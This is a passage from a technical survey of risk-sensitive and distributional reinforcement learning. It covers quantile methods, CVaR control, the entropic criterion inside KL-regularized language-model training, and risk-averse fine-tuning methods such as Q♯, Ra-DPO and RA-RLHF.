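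Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, instead fixed the probabilities and learned the returns. For each action, their network outputs K numbers q₁ to q_K, which estimate the quantiles at levels τ_i = (i − 0.5)/K. It learns them with the quantile regression loss, which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) traces to Koenker and Bassett (1978). If u is a sampled return minus the estimate, the loss is

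L_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

At τ = 0.1, each sample above the estimate pushes it up by 0.1 of a step, and each sample below pushes it down by 0.9. The pushes balance when 10% of samples are below the estimate, so it settles at the 0.1-quantile. Each sample gives an unbiased gradient for that quantile.

The resulting algorithm, QR-DQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that trains a neural network to play Atari video games. For each sampled transition, it chooses the next action a′ with the highest average estimate and reduces

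(1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j L_{τ_i}(r + γq_j(s′,a′) − q_i(s,a))

The algorithm thus adjusts every current estimate in response to every next-state estimate. In practice, it uses a version of the loss that is quadratic for small errors, which makes training smoother.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the fixed list of levels with a network that takes any level τ between 0 and 1 as an input and outputs the return at that quantile. Each update draws two random levels, τ for the current estimate and τ′ for the next state's estimate. It then applies L_τ to the difference between the current estimate and the reward plus the discounted next estimate. To choose an action, the agent averages the network's outputs over random levels. Drawing the levels uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean, and drawing them uniformly between 0 and α gives CVaR. Other ways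 of drawing them give other distortion risk measures, which average the quantiles with unequal weights. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same method for costs, but draws levels between α and 1 because high costs are the bad outcomes.

On Atari games, C51 scored much higher than a comparable algorithm that learned only means, and Dabney and colleagues reported that QR-DQN significantly outperformed C51. *QUOTA* (2018) credits implicit quantile networks with a further gain. But these comparisons measured average scores from agents that maximized the mean, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods handle risk. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) noted that little theory explained the gains, and that it was unclear whether they extended beyond deep networks to simpler tasks.

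### What backward updates can compute exactly

Updating estimates from next-state estimates can introduce errors even with unlimited data. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland et al., 2019) studies this problem and calls a set of statistics Bellman closed if their values at one step can be computed exactly from their values at the next step, together with the rewards and probabilities. The mean is Bellman closed, and so are the first K moments together, as Sobel's recursion shows for K = 2. Among statistics that are averages of some function of the discounted return, essentially only the moments qualify. The statistics that C51 and QR-DQN learn are not Bellman closed.

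A quantile of a state's return generally can't be computed from the same quantile of each next state's return, as the median shows. Suppose the next state is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and A always returns 0. If B always returns 10, the overall return is 10 with probability 0.6, so its median is 10. If B instead returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, B's median is still 10, but the overall return is 0 with probability 0.64, so its median is 0. The next-state medians are 0 and 10 in both cases, so no rule that uses only those medians can be right in both. QR-DQN approximates each next state's full return distribution by treating its K quantile estimates as equally likely returns. The approximation error usually shrinks as K increases, but more training data can't remove it.

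Choosing the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, for undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, dynamic programming can exactly optimize only exponential utilities, with the mean as a limiting case.

The reason resembles the one behind the theorem on time-consistent risk measures. A backward calculation chooses each action using only the distribution of future rewards, so the choice must not depend on rewards already received or on branches the process didn't take. Under a mild continuity condition, only linear and exponential utilities meet both requirements.

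Learning the full distribution does not avoid this limit. Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional methods can optimize only criteria that ordinary dynamic programming already handles exactly, and that they have other benefits, notably stability. The limit applies to methods that choose an action using only the current state and the distribution of future rewards. Methods that also track past rewards can optimize more criteria.

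### The error of acting greedily on CVaR

The simplest way to use a learned return distribution for risk-averse control is to choose the action whose future return has the highest CVaR in each state. The learner also uses this rule to choose the next action when it updates the distribution. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proved that this greedy method can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

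Two problems with α = 0.4, each with up to two tosses of a fair coin, show how. Winning the first toss pays 1 and ends the process. After a loss, the second toss pays 1 or 0. The full gamble pays 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise, so its static CVaR is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.4 = 0.375. In one problem, the decision-maker can take a sure 0.05 instead of the full gamble. In the other, the sure 0.05 is offered only after losing the first toss, in place of the second toss.

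| When the choice comes | Greedy choice | Best static choice | Best nested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | Gamble | Gamble | Sure 0.05 |
| After losing the first toss | Sure 0.05 | Gamble | Sure 0.05 |

Before the first toss, the greedy method compares 0.375 with 0.05 and gambles. Under the nested measure, the second toss is worth 0, so the whole gamble is too. After a loss, the greedy method compares the single remaining toss, whose CVaR is 0, with 0.05 and takes the sure amount. This reduces the static CVaR of the whole plan from 0.375 to 0.05. The greedy method treats all future rewards as one distribution, as static CVaR does, but it selects a new worst 40% in every state, as nested CVaR does. The best static policy in both cases depends only on the current state, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the loss.

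The error affects several published algorithms. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) lists five papers that use this approach, including the one on implicit quantile networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still states that drawing quantile levels from a distorted distribution yields policies that maximize the corresponding risk measure. This is true for a single decision but not in general for a sequence of decisions.

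Lim and Malik also measured the effect in a three-step task where one action had a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The noisier action is better for the total return when α exceeds roughly 0.6, but it is better for a single step only when α exceeds roughly 0.8. Between these levels, the greedy method was too cautious in the last step. On the Atari game Asterix, after 30 million steps with α = 0.25, the greedy method did worse than a risk-neutral agent in both mean and CVaR. That result comes from one game and three random seeds.

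### Repairs that keep track of past rewards

Lim and Malik fixed the method by having the agent track a threshold η, as Bäuerle and Ott did. The agent chooses its first action by CVaR and sets η to the α-quantile of that action's estimated return. After each reward r, it updates the threshold to (η − r)/γ. It chooses each later action to minimize the expected shortfall below the threshold, which it computes from the learned quantiles. The learner uses the same rule in its updates.

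In the second coin problem, the 0.4-quantile of the full gamble is 1. After losing the first toss, the agent compares an average shortfall of 0.5 if it tosses again with a shortfall of 0.95 if it takes the sure amount, so it correctly gambles.

The repair did better than the greedy method at deciding when to exercise stock options. The agents trained on simulated prices fitted to 2005–2015 data for ten large companies and were tested on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The gain was largest at low α. On Asterix, the repaired agents had more concentrated returns and a better CVaR overall.

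The proof, however, covers only problems where the best policy depends only on the current state. Under further conditions, it shows that this policy's return distribution is a fixed point of the update, but not that learning reaches it. In the coin problem, the wrong policy can also persist. If the agent expects to take the sure 0.05, the 0.4-quantile is 0.05. With that threshold, the sure amount has no shortfall and the second toss has an average shortfall of 0.025, so the agent again takes the sure amount. The method also stores only one distribution per state and action, although the best policy may depend on past rewards.

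A complete repair makes the past reward part of the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires et al., 2025) does this by learning a separate return distribution for each combination of state and stock, a running total of the rewards so far. After a reward r, a stock c becomes (c + r)/γ. For CVaR, the stock starts at −η and the agent maximizes E[min(c + G, 0)], the negative of the expected shortfall, where G is the future return. The paper associates Lim and Malik's method with a partial version of this approach. Its proofs follow classical dynamic programming theory, using techniques from distributional policy evaluation for the return distributions and new results for the stock.

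Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the same kind of state for a wider family of criteria:

OCE(R) = max_η { η + E[u(R − η)] }

The function u determines the criterion:

| Criterion | u(t) |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | −(1/α) max(−t, 0) |
| Entropic criterion, λ < 0 | (exp(λt) − 1)/λ |
| Mean minus c times the variance | t − ct² |

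As in Bäuerle and Ott's method, fixing η leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in the larger state, here with u(R − η) as the final reward. Existing risk-neutral algorithms can therefore solve the problem for each η, and an outer search chooses η. Wang and colleagues give a version that explores optimistically, with performance bounds, and a policy-gradient version that they prove converges to the global optimum when rewards are discrete. The reduction doesn't contradict Mannor and Tsitsiklis's hardness result for variance, because the number of possible past totals, and therefore the size of the larger state space, can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

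The CVaR policy gradient avoids the greedy error because it weights complete episodes and so follows the static criterion. It can still miss the best plan if the policy depends only on the current state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* criticizes most policy-gradient methods for this restriction. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* accepts it for simplicity and cites several papers in which such policies performed well. Tamar and colleagues had also used one for Tetris. However, Wang and colleagues built a small test problem in which every such policy fails, and their own algorithms learned the optimal policy.

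## The exponential-utility recursion inside KL-regularized training

KL-regularized training maximizes an average, yet the best score it can reach is an exponential-utility criterion. For a single prompt, that score is β log Z, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. Writing E_ref for this average and λ for 1/β gives

β log Z = β log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)] = (1/λ) log E_ref[exp(λr(x,y))]

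The best score is therefore the entropic criterion of the reference policy's rewards, with a positive, risk-seeking λ.

In the three-response example, the reference policy's rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.44. The small-λ approximation, the mean plus the variance over 2β, comes close to the exact value until β is small:

| β | Best score | Mean + variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
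| 1 | 0.844 | 0.820 |
| 0.5 | 1.094 | 1.040 |
| 0.1 | 1.770 | 2.800 |

At β = 0.1 the approximation exceeds 2, the highest reward available, while the exact score approaches 2 as β shrinks. At β = 0, the setting used in some of the work that *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* cites, no finite λ corresponds to the objective.

In the dual form of the criterion, a hypothetical helper could shift probability towards good outcomes, with a penalty of 1/λ per unit of KL divergence. Here training makes that shift, and the penalty is β per unit. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy has a mean reward of 0.5 on each of two prompts. On the first prompt every response gets 0.5, and on the second half the responses get 1 and half get 0. The best achievable scores, after subtracting the KL penalty, are 0.50 and 0.93. Training can't improve on the first prompt, but on the second it can roughly double the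 probability of the good responses for a penalty of about 0.07. For a given mean reward, spread in the reference policy's rewards raises the best achievable score because training can favor the better responses.

The trained policy is risk-neutral toward noise in the grader's scores. Suppose the grader gives the third response 0 or 4 with equal probability instead of always giving it 2. The optimal policy stays the same because the objective depends only on each response's mean score. A decision-maker with λ = 1 would value that response at 3.33 instead of 2.

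### The value of a prefix

The same criterion applies partway through a response. Let h be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, and let ha be the prefix after adding token a. Define

V(h) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | h]

where the average is over the reference policy's completions of h. Averaging over completions is the same as averaging over the next token and then over what follows it, so

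V(h) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|h) exp(V(ha)/β)

and V equals the reward once the response is complete. The corresponding next-token policy is

π_opt(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) exp((V(ha) − V(h))/β)

The recursion guarantees that these probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying them over a whole response cancels every intermediate value and leaves π_ref(y|x) exp((r − V(x))/β). This is the whole-response optimum, because V(x) = β log Z.

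This is Howard and Matheson's 1972 recursion with λ = 1/β, except that the reference policy's token probabilities replace the transition probabilities and there is no maximum over actions. It is time-consistent for the same reason. Once the model reaches h, the penalty already incurred for earlier tokens is the same for every completion, so it doesn't change which continuation is best. The remaining problem has the same form and the same β, so solving it again at h gives the same next-token probabilities. There is no discount factor, so λ stays constant throughout the response.

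Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, state this result for any process with deterministic transitions and credit it to earlier work, including Piché and co-authors (2018). They use a small tree to show what goes wrong when the ordinary mean replaces V. Going left gives a reward of 0.1. Going right leads to another choice, where the reference policy gets 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for a mean of 0.05.

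At β = 0.1, however, the right branch has a value of 0.1 log(0.95 + 0.05e¹⁰) ≈ 0.70. If the reference policy is equally likely to go either way, the optimal policy goes right 99.8% of the time. Two earlier methods, controlled decoding and value augmented sampling, instead multiply each token's reference probability by exp(mean reward/β). They would go left 62% of the time, for a regularized score of 0.32, compared with the optimal 0.63. As β approaches 0, their probability of going left approaches 1 and their average reward approaches 0.1, although a reward of 1 is available.

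Zhou and colleagues also compare the KL divergences in this limit, giving log(1/p_L) for controlled decoding and log(1/p_R) for the optimum, where p_L and p_R are the reference probabilities of going left and right. The second value omits the choice inside the right branch, which adds log 20 (about 3.0). With this term included, the optimum can have the larger divergence, and it does when the two branches are equally likely.

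### Learning the reference policy's rewards

Q♯ turns the formula for V into an algorithm. It leaves the reference model's weights alone and trains a smaller network to steer its choice of tokens. For each prefix and possible next token, the network estimates the distribution of rewards that the reference policy would get by completing the response. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a single number p, the chance of success, describes this distribution. The steered model then chooses token a with probability proportional to

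π_ref(a|h) [1 − p(h,a) + p(h,a) exp(1/β)]

To generate training data, the steered model writes the beginning of a response, because the network will have to evaluate such prefixes when it is used for steering. The reference model takes over at a random point and finishes the response, because V depends on the rewards its completions receive. The final reward becomes the label for every prefix from that point on. The network learns from these labels by ordinary supervised learning, and the process repeats with the improved steering.

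The training target therefore stays fixed, whereas C51 and QR-DQN update their estimates towards other estimates that also change during training. The network also doesn't depend on β, so the user can choose β when generating text.

With right-or-wrong rewards, controlled decoding needs the same number p as Q♯, since p is also the mean reward, but the two methods weight tokens differently. At β = 0.1, raising a token's p by 0.1 multiplies its relative probability under controlled decoding by e, whether p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 0.9. Under Q♯, the factor is about 2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. For small β, Q♯'s policy is close to the reference policy conditioned on success, which has a KL divergence of log(1/p₀) from the reference policy, where p₀ is the pass rate on the prompt. Controlled decoding has no such limit, because it moves towards the single token with the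 highest p at every step.

The experiments agree with this. Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters as references, a 1-billion-parameter network to steer them, and β = 0.1. They tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 competition problems from the MATH set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the KL divergence from the reference in brackets:

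| Problems and reference model | Reference | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

The clearest difference is in the divergence, which Q♯ cut by half or more. Its accuracy lead over controlled decoding is 0.6 to 2.2 points, and with 500 problems the standard error of a single accuracy is already about 2 points. When Zhou and colleagues made β smaller, the divergence of controlled decoding grew rapidly and its accuracy fell below that of the unsteered reference, while Q♯ remained stable.

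The 1-billion-parameter network could also steer a much larger model. It raised the MATH accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gain was about 1 point, and majority-vote accuracy over eight answers fell slightly.

Other design choices mattered about as much as the formula. On held-out problems, training on every prefix after the takeover instead of only the first added 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. Predicting a distribution instead of fitting the value by squared error added 0.9 and 2.0, and a second round of data collection added a little over 1 point on each.

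They also tested a path-finding task in which several paths lead out from a central node and the model has to write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to pick a first step at random and follow that path, so with d paths it succeeds 1/d of the time. Fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did no better, while Q♯ was almost always right. Controlled decoding did about as well as Q♯, so the result favors steering the model with learned values over changing its weights, but it doesn't favor either method's formula for those values.

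The exponential average brings back an old problem, because rare high rewards dominate it. Zhou and colleagues proved that their method approaches the optimum if transitions are deterministic and the network can represent the true reward distributions. Their general bound grows exponentially with 1/β. They argue that for right-or-wrong rewards, the exponential can be replaced by 1/p, where p is the reference model's probability of reaching a correct answer from a given prefix, so the bound needn't depend on β. But they take the largest 1/p over all prefixes the reference model can reach, including those that already contain a wrong final answer, where p is zero. The worst case is therefore still exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

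### Static and nested CVaR over tokens

Static CVaR lacks the time consistency of the entropic criterion, but this matters much less in text generation than in a general MDP. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *CurveRL* that when only the final outcome earns a reward, the token-level MDP effectively reduces to a one-step contextual bandit. A one-step problem has no later decision that could reverse the initial plan.

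The token-level view leads to the same conclusion. Bäuerle and Ott's method adds a variable to the state, the threshold η minus the rewards received so far. If the only reward comes at the end, this variable stays at η throughout the response. If rewards came earlier, the prefix would still determine them, because it contains everything that has happened.

Committing to a policy is also easier with a trained language model, because training fixes the weights before generation begins. The weights determine the probability of every token after every prefix, so the policy doesn't change partway through a response.

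The problem can return if a program steers the model during generation. A decoder that chose each token by the CVaR of its possible completions would follow the greedy rule that Lim and Malik showed is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. To optimize static CVaR, the decoder would have to fix the threshold η at the start and compare tokens by their expected shortfall below η.

In the adversarial form of CVaR with tail fraction α, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Static CVaR applies this limit once, to the whole response. Nested CVaR applies it at each of the T tokens, so the adversary can multiply the probability of a response by up to α^(−T), as long as no probability exceeds 1.

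Suppose a response has two tokens, each good or bad with equal probability, and the reward is 0 if both are bad and 1 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.75. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the responses consists of the quarter that fail and an equal number that succeed, so the static CVaR is 0.5. The nested version first computes the CVaR after each possible first token, which is 0 after a bad token and 1 after a good one. The worst half of those two values is 0, so the nested CVaR is 0. The nested adversary raises the probability of failure from 0.25 to 1, a factor of α⁻² = 4.

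The factor grows with response length. At α = 0.9 and T = 200 it is about 1.4 billion, compared with 1.11 for the static version. For example, suppose each token has a 10% chance of securing a reward of 1, and the reward is 0 only if none of the 200 tokens does so. The probability of a reward of 0 is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, so the mean and the static CVaR are both almost exactly 1. But the nested CVaR is 0, because the worst 90% of outcomes at every step are those in which the token doesn't secure the reward.

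A level that seems mild for one decision is therefore extreme when applied to every token. To limit the total factor over 200 tokens to 1/0.9, the level for each token would have to be about 0.9995. Even then, the criterion would depend on response length, so the same α would mean something different for short and long answers.

### Ra-DPO and the risk of drift

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, apply a nested criterion to token-level training. Their method, Ra-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses that people have compared. DPO uses the relation r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z to express rewards through the policy, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the terms with Z cancel, and the difference in reward is

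u = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

DPO then minimizes −log σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the modeled probability that a person prefers y_w.

Zhang and colleagues start from a recursion over prefixes:

Q(h,a) = Φ(V(ha)), with V(h) = E_π[Q(h,a)]

Here Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR or the entropic criterion, and V equals the reward at the end. At each prefix, the method maximizes the reference policy's risk-adjusted advantage (the value of a token relative to that of the prefix) minus β times the KL divergence. The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(Q_ref(h,a)/β). This is the steering rule of controlled decoding with Φ added, so Zhou and colleagues' objection also applies.

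The derivation has its own weaknesses. Once the model has chosen token a, V(ha) is a constant, and the risk measure Φ leaves constants unchanged. It has an effect only because a later step applies it to the random choice of the next token. That step also replaces −Φ(−X) with Φ(X), which is correct for the mean but not for a tail average. The resulting loss is therefore easier to defend as a design choice than as a consequence of the nested objective.

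The loss adds a drift term for each response y,

D(y) = Σ_t Φ[log(π_ref(a|h_t)/π(a|h_t))]

where h_t is the prefix before token t of the response and a is a random token from the reference policy. If Φ is the mean, each term is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the direction in J_β, and the method reduces to an earlier one called TDPO. The first version of Ra-DPO replaces u by u − βD(y_l) + βD(y_w). Minimizing the loss thus discourages drift along the rejected response and encourages it along the preferred one. The second version puts a weight between 0.3 and 0.9 on the two terms and blocks the gradient of D(y_w), so it only discourages drift.

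Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. The log-ratio of reference to trained probability is about −0.10 for the first token and 2.30 for the second, with a mean of 0.14 under the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues set the CVaR parameter between 0.95 and 0.99. Read literally, their formula averages the largest 1% to 5% of log-ratios, so the drift term is 2.30. If the parameter were instead the fraction to include, the term at 0.95 would be about 0.16, close to TDPO's 0.14.

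On either reading, the criterion measures drift from the reference policy, not risk in the reward. The term in this example would be the same whether the second token began an insult or a correct answer. A model with little drift can still produce bad responses if the reference model does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, because it is meant to preserve the reference model's abilities.

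The experiments used GPT-2 Large, trained on film reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on about 170,000 conversations in which people had compared two replies from an assistant. The two measures were drift and accuracy, where accuracy is how often the trained policy's implied reward was higher for the preferred reply. Ra-DPO generally matched or exceeded TDPO in accuracy and drifted less. The lower drift is unsurprising, since the loss penalizes it directly.

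On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing models, the second version of Ra-DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%, compared with 53.9% for the first version, 53.0% and 52.2% for the two versions of TDPO, and 44.7% for DPO. Zhang and colleagues name GPT-4 as the opponent but also describe the comparisons as based on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Models this small are unlikely to beat GPT-4, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages. None of the tests measured the worst rewards, so they provide no evidence that the nested criterion protects against bad responses.

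### Tools and random environments

Many models now work over several turns, calling a tool, reading its output and continuing. Tool outputs enter the prefix, but the policy doesn't choose them, so *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) leaves their tokens out of the policy's probability. The environment's probabilities for these tokens are the same under the trained and reference policies, so they cancel in the log-ratio and add nothing to the penalty.

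*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes most practical settings as deterministic, including mathematics with symbolic checkers and code with deterministic tests. Other environments add a second source of randomness. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls the transitions of a tool-using agent deterministic because each new state is the old text followed by the tool call and its output. This is true once the output is known, but the output can be random when the model makes the call.

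The correct recursion treats the two kinds of randomness differently. If o is the tool's output after the model takes action a, then

Q(h,a) = E_o[V(hao)]

V(h) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|h) exp(Q(h,a)/β)

Zhou and colleagues give the same equations for a general MDP before they assume deterministic transitions. The first equation takes the ordinary mean over environment transitions because training can't make a favorable tool output more likely. Applying β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] to whole trajectories takes the exponential average over the environment's randomness too, as if training could change it.

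Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats control as inference about which actions someone would have taken, given that the trajectory turned out well. With deterministic transitions, this gives the exact recursion. With random transitions, the value of an action becomes its reward plus the log-average-exponential of the next state's value, so the resulting behavior is risk-seeking, and a single excellent outcome can outweigh many likely, terrible ones. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, had also found that applying Bayesian inference directly to control problems leads to risk-sensitive control.

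For example, suppose an agent can use a reliable tool that always gives a reward of 0.5, or an unreliable one that gives 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The reference policy uses each half the time, and β = 0.1.

| | Correct recursion | Whole-trajectory formula |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the reliable tool | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value of the unreliable tool | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Probability of using the unreliable tool | 0.05 | 0.97 |
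| Predicted regularized score | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Actual regularized score | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The whole-trajectory formula predicts a score of 0.77, but its policy scores 0.15. The reference policy scores 0.35 without any training.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this error optimism bias and gives the example of a lottery, where buying a ticket looks like a good decision given that the buyer won. Its remedy, like that of Levine's framework, is to keep the environment's true probabilities and change only the action probabilities. Ordinary policy-gradient training does this automatically, because it samples tool outputs from the real environment and averages the rewards. The error can arise in methods that rely on the closed-form solution, such as Q♯.

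Fixing the problem requires separating the model's randomness from the environment's, which learning the reward distribution more accurately would not do. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and an agent can either call a tool that works half the time or write a solution itself, which the reference model does correctly 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, the tool call is worth 0.5. Writing the solution is worth about 0.77, because training can raise the success rate to nearly 1 for a penalty of about 0.23. The whole-trajectory formula also gives 0.77 for writing the solution, but it gives 0.93 for the tool call, so it ranks the wrong option first.

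The correct value is therefore not law invariant when the environment is random. It is still time-consistent because it is a nested measure of the kind Beiglböck and colleagues describe, whose one-step rule can change from step to step. Here the rule is the entropic criterion when the model chooses a token and the mean when the environment responds.

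## Risk-averse fine-tuning and the place of the KL penalty, from 2024

At NeurIPS 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues presented RA-RLHF, a risk-averse form of RLHF that uses CVaR to concentrate training on the worst cases. They wanted a model that gives an acceptable continuation even when the prompt is hostile or toxic. Like ordinary RLHF, the method has a KL penalty. Risk aversion can change the best policy for a prompt a great deal if the risk measure applies to the reward alone, but in principle it doesn't change that policy at any α if the measure applies to the reward after the penalty is subtracted.

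### How RA-RLHF works

Training starts from a model that has already learned from positive or non-toxic text, so some of its responses are good from the outset. This reduces the danger of blindness to success. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of B prompts (128 in the main GPT-2 experiments) and generate one response to each.
2. Score every response with a fixed reward model.
3. Keep the B₀ responses with the lowest returns and discard the rest.
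4. Update the model on the kept responses, and adjust β.

RA-RLHF in effect takes ordinary RLHF steps on the worst part of each batch. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change each token's probability. A critic estimates the expected return at each token, and PPO reinforces responses that did better than this estimate. A response from the worst part of the batch can therefore become more likely, whereas the CVaR gradient never gives a tail episode a positive weight.

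The number B₀ falls gradually, as in Greenberg's schedule. It equals the batch size for the first 30 iterations, then shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches αB after 95% of training. In the film-review experiment, with α = 0.4 and 194 iterations, B₀ reaches its final value of 52 at iteration 185. Training therefore uses the nominal α for only the last ten iterations and keeps about 73% of the responses over the whole run.

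Each prompt has one response in the batch, so a low return can come from a difficult prompt or from a poor response to an easy one. RA-RLHF therefore measures risk across prompts as well as across responses, and when prompts differ widely in difficulty, it mostly selects difficult prompts.

The paper is less clear about which return the program sorts by. Chaudhary and colleagues' description of the algorithm computes each return with the reward model and then selects the lowest, which suggests the program sorts by the raw score. But in the checklist that accompanies the paper, they say they apply CVaR to the regularized reward, so that risk reflects both the score and the quality of the language. The checklist is more explicit, but only the released code can show which account is right. The update uses the regularized reward in either case.

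The two rankings can differ noticeably. The controller for β targets a KL divergence of 6, which gives an average penalty of 1.2 at the starting value of β = 0.2, compared with scores of about −3 on the hardest film-review prompts. If the program sorts by raw score, the method is also a hybrid, because a response above the cut incurs no penalty in that update.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

The main tests used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In the IMDB task, the model continues a film review and the reward is a classifier's sentiment score. In the other two tasks, it continues comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (Jigsaw) or web text (RealToxicityPrompts), and a higher score means less toxicity. The table gives average scores on low-scoring prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs in brackets:

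| Task | Supervised start | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −2.47 | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw | 0.53 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

RA-RLHF also beat Quark, an earlier method for training away unwanted behavior, on all three tasks. RA-RLHF's lead over ordinary RLHF was largest on IMDB but also least certain there, at about twice its standard error. The results on the two toxicity tasks varied much less between runs.

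These numbers are averages over difficult prompts, not CVaRs of the model's responses. On IMDB, the "tail" consists of prompts that score −2.5 or lower. On the toxicity tasks, the cut-off is +5, which is above GPT-2's average score of 3.58 on RealToxicityPrompts, so that tail may not be a small minority of the prompts. A model could do well on this measure and still occasionally give a terrible response to an ordinary prompt.

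The gains came with higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a given text. On a fixed set of positive IMDB reviews, perplexity was 39.6 for the supervised model, 44.3 for ordinary RLHF and 47.4 for RA-RLHF. These figures show how far each model has moved from the language of those reviews, not how well its own responses read, though Chaudhary and colleagues take them as evidence that the RA-RLHF model's text is coherent. They report separately that RA-RLHF didn't shorten its responses or start repeating a word such as "great".

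GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, gave a similar result in a single run. On the hardest IMDB prompts, RA-RLHF scored −1.11 with a perplexity of 23.0, and ordinary RLHF scored −1.51 with a perplexity of 22.1. Because memory and computing time were limited, the batch size was 8, training stopped after 70% of the data, and the reference policy was a fine-tuned GPT-2. The KL penalty therefore pulled the larger model towards a much smaller one.

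RA-RLHF also scored higher than ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts, by 1.24 to 1.01 for GPT-J on IMDB and by 4.58 to 4.29 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts. Chaudhary and colleagues present this as a further advantage, but it is also puzzling, because ordinary RLHF, unlike RA-RLHF, maximizes an average.

### One policy for many risk levels

RA-RLHF has to train a new model for every risk level α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single policy π(y|x,α) that takes α as an input, so users can choose it when generating text. They suggest a small α for uses such as medical advice and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing.

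Their objective applies CVaR separately to each prompt. Training maximizes CVaR_α(G) averaged over random prompts and values of α, where G is the regularized reward of a response and CVaR is taken over the model's possible responses to one prompt. They attribute the same objective to RA-RLHF, but its batches contain only one response per prompt, which isn't enough to measure that kind of risk.

Instead of sorting responses, the method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. A small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α. The policy then moves in the direction

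E[(η − max(η − G, 0)/α − (β/α) 1{G ≤ η}) ∇ log π]

The last term in the brackets is there because G depends on the policy. For a given threshold network, averaging over any number of responses gives an unbiased estimate of this direction.

Liu and colleagues feed the risk level α into the model by adding five sets of adjustments to some of its attention parameters. A small gating network mixes the five sets according to α. These additions increase the parameter count by about 1% and the training time by 8%. Writing α into the prompt worked less well.

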